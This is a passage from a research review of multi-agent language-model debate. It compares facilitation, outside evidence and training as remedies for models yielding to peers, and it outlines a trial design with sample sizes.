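For outside evidence, timing may matter more than skill. In Shu's code-judging panels, the evidence came from a program that ran each piece of code on a fifth of its tests, and the program's verdict replaced one judge's vote. With seven judges, replacing one vote can change the outcome only if the split is 4–3. Shu tried replacing each judge's vote on 291 pieces of code, for 2,037 replacements in total. Before the debate, 8 replacements changed the panel's decision, all for the better, though they involved only two pieces of code. After one, two or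 three rounds of debate, no replacement changed the decision.

This result is a reason to collect evidence early, while the panel still disagrees. Outside evidence may still be useful after a debate. This outsider had a single vote and couldn't show the judges which test had failed. Seeing the failed test might have changed several minds.

Speaking order allows another indirect comparison. *When Order Matters* grouped one stronger model with two copies of a weaker one and had them take turns for four rounds, using ten pairings that included Gemini 3 Flash. When the stronger model spoke last, it had less influence and the panel was less accurate. A facilitator could fix this simply by letting the stronger model speak first. When it did speak last, a prompt that made it less agreeable restored some of its influence and improved accuracy. Making agents more extraverted mainly changed how much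 they wrote.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues used training to remove an order effect, but in their debates the stronger model did worse when it spoke first, the opposite of the effect in *When Order Matters*. A difference in procedure could explain this. In their debates, both models answered separately before the discussion, so the first speaker was also the first to face pressure. In *When Order Matters*, only the first speaker answers without having read anyone else's answer. A rule about who speaks first may therefore stop working when the procedure changes, while a debater that does well in either position would not need the rule.

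### What each approach requires

The costs differ even where the gains can't be compared. This table draws on all the experiments described so far, so its comparisons are indirect:

| | Prompts and fixed rules | Outside viewpoint | Trained moderator or controller | Trained debaters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Instructions, speaking order, who hears whom | What the debaters read | When the debate stops, or who hears whom | The debaters' weights |
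| Needs the debaters' weights? | No | No | No | Yes |
| Needs known answers? | Only to choose good settings | Only to check that the outsider is reliable | Yes, for training | Usually, for training |
| Cost per debate | Very low | Another model or tool, and more text to read | Extra processing each round, sometimes offset by shorter debates | None beyond the debate itself, unless training lengthens answers |
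| Cost in advance | Small tests | Finding a source with different errors | Training a small model | Training each debating model |
| Unfamiliar partners | Easy to apply, but partners may react differently | Any panel can read the evidence | May need retraining | Small loss in one mild test, otherwise untested |
| Typical failure | A wrong dissenter becomes stubborn | A right panel changes its answer | The debate stops before a correction | The model learns to hold out or give way regardless of the reasons |

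For many users, the choice depends on whether they have access to the model's weights. Those who can only use a model through a company's service often can't retrain it, so they have to use facilitation. Training makes more financial sense for someone who runs the same kind of debate millions of times, because its cost is spread over all of them, while a facilitator adds a cost to each debate.

### Why the cause of yielding matters

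Language models may overreact when their peers appear to agree. Kumarappan and Mujoo found that models yielded to their peers even without training on human feedback, and that one correct dissenter often restored the right answer. If this overreaction is the main problem, a facilitator can disrupt the apparent agreement without retraining the debaters.

Alternatively, debaters may misjudge how likely they and their peers are to be right. If so, a facilitator would have to correct that misjudgment in every debate, while training could correct it once.

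KAIROS gives the first explanation some support. Rapport strongly affected whether models yielded to their peers but hardly changed their confidence, so a loss of confidence doesn't seem to explain the extra yielding. Getting better at the questions wasn't enough to prevent yielding, since the models trained without peers lost the most accuracy when peers were present.

Neither explanation implies only one remedy, though. A model's reaction to agreement also depends on its weights, and training with peers did reduce the loss. Software can correct a miscalibrated confidence score without training the debaters, as Lin and Hooi's software did.

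The choice between facilitation and training may depend on whether an agent needs to be less willing to change its answer or better at judging when to. Hao and colleagues told agents not to switch "merely because other agents selected a different option". This reduced helpful switches as well as harmful ones, so the agents became more reluctant to switch but no better at judging when they should. After Liu and colleagues' training, agents made more helpful switches and fewer harmful ones, as would be expected if their judgment had improved.

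That pattern doesn't clearly favor training the debaters, because Wu and colleagues' controllers also achieved it by choosing which peers each agent read. Those controllers, Liu and colleagues' debaters, and the cautious component in He and colleagues' experiment had all learned from questions with known answers. Perhaps some part of the system has to learn from its mistakes, but which part matters less.

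### Combining them

Training and an outside viewpoint can make up for each other's weaknesses. When no debater can find the right answer, training doesn't help much, but an outsider may have it. Training can then help keep the debaters from ignoring the outsider.

In the earlier worked example, adding an outsider left accuracy unchanged when 80% of panels were right beforehand. If training raised the chance that a wrong panel adopts the outsider's right answer from 40% to 60%, and lowered the chance that the outsider misleads a right panel from 5% to 2.5%, the outsider would correct 6% of all panels and mislead 2%. Accuracy would rise by 4 percentage points. These values are invented, and no experiment has measured them for trained debaters.

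The combination could also backfire, because a debater trained to resist mistaken peers may resist a correct outsider too. To avoid this, its training would need to include outsiders who are sometimes right and sometimes wrong, for the same reason that Stengel-Eskin and colleagues needed examples of both resistance and acceptance.

There is little direct evidence on combining facilitation with training. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, using varied first answers and confidence training together improved Qwen by almost the sum of their separate gains, but improved Llama no more than training alone. Hao and colleagues also combined the two by having a trained model choose which agents received their instruction to resist, but the instruction still blocked good changes.

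### A trial that could settle the question

A fair trial would give the same questions to the same base models and cross three kinds of debater with two kinds of conversation:

| | Ordinary debate | Debate with an outside viewpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Baseline | Facilitation alone |
| Trained on the questions without peers | Effect of better answers | The same, with facilitation |
| Trained in debates, with a penalty for harmful flips | Training alone | Combination |

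The middle row matters because in KAIROS more than half of the improvement came from training without peers. Without that row, better problem-solving would be mistaken for better debating. Another group could be used to test penalizing dominance instead of harmful flips.

The outsider should be a model or tool without access to the answer key, and researchers should measure its accuracy separately. It would send its message after the agents have answered privately and before they read one another's answers. Some panels should receive the message only after the first round, to test the effect of timing. Others should receive an irrelevant message of the same length instead, to separate the effect of the content from that of extra text.

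Researchers should also compare every group with a majority vote over its own first answers and with a reflection control that has the same number of chances to reconsider. All groups should have the same computing budget per question, and any surplus should go to more first answers for the vote. The instructions must allow the same amount of reasoning with and without peers, which KAIROS may not have done. Researchers should report the computing used for training separately, since its share per debate depends on how often people use the model.

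They would then sort the panels by their starting answers: a right majority, a wrong majority with at least one right member, or no right member. In each group, they would count helpful and harmful flips and subtract those that also occur in the reflection control. They would need to oversample wrong majorities, which are rare on easy questions. Unreadable answers should count as wrong, because dropping them in Shu's experiment removed many of the closest votes, where a remedy is most able to change the result.

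Trained debaters will start with different answers from untrained ones, so the trial has to run twice. In one run, each panel uses its own first answers, which measures the total benefit. In the other, every panel starts from the same saved answers, which isolates how it handles the discussion. A further test should replace some of the trained debaters' partners with unfamiliar models, including one that always claims to be certain.

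The trial would have to be larger than most in this field. If two methods give different results on 10% of questions, researchers need about 900 questions for the conventional 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference in accuracy, and about 2,000 for a two-point difference. To compare the methods within each starting group, they would need similar numbers of questions in every group.

Training would be hard to justify if the outsider eliminates most harmful flips among untrained debaters and leaves the helpful ones intact. The case for training would be stronger if the outsider reduces both kinds of flip, while trained debaters can tell good reasons from bad ones, even with unfamiliar partners. Panels in which no debater has the right answer are a different test, because the outsider has to supply the answer and the debaters have to recognise it.
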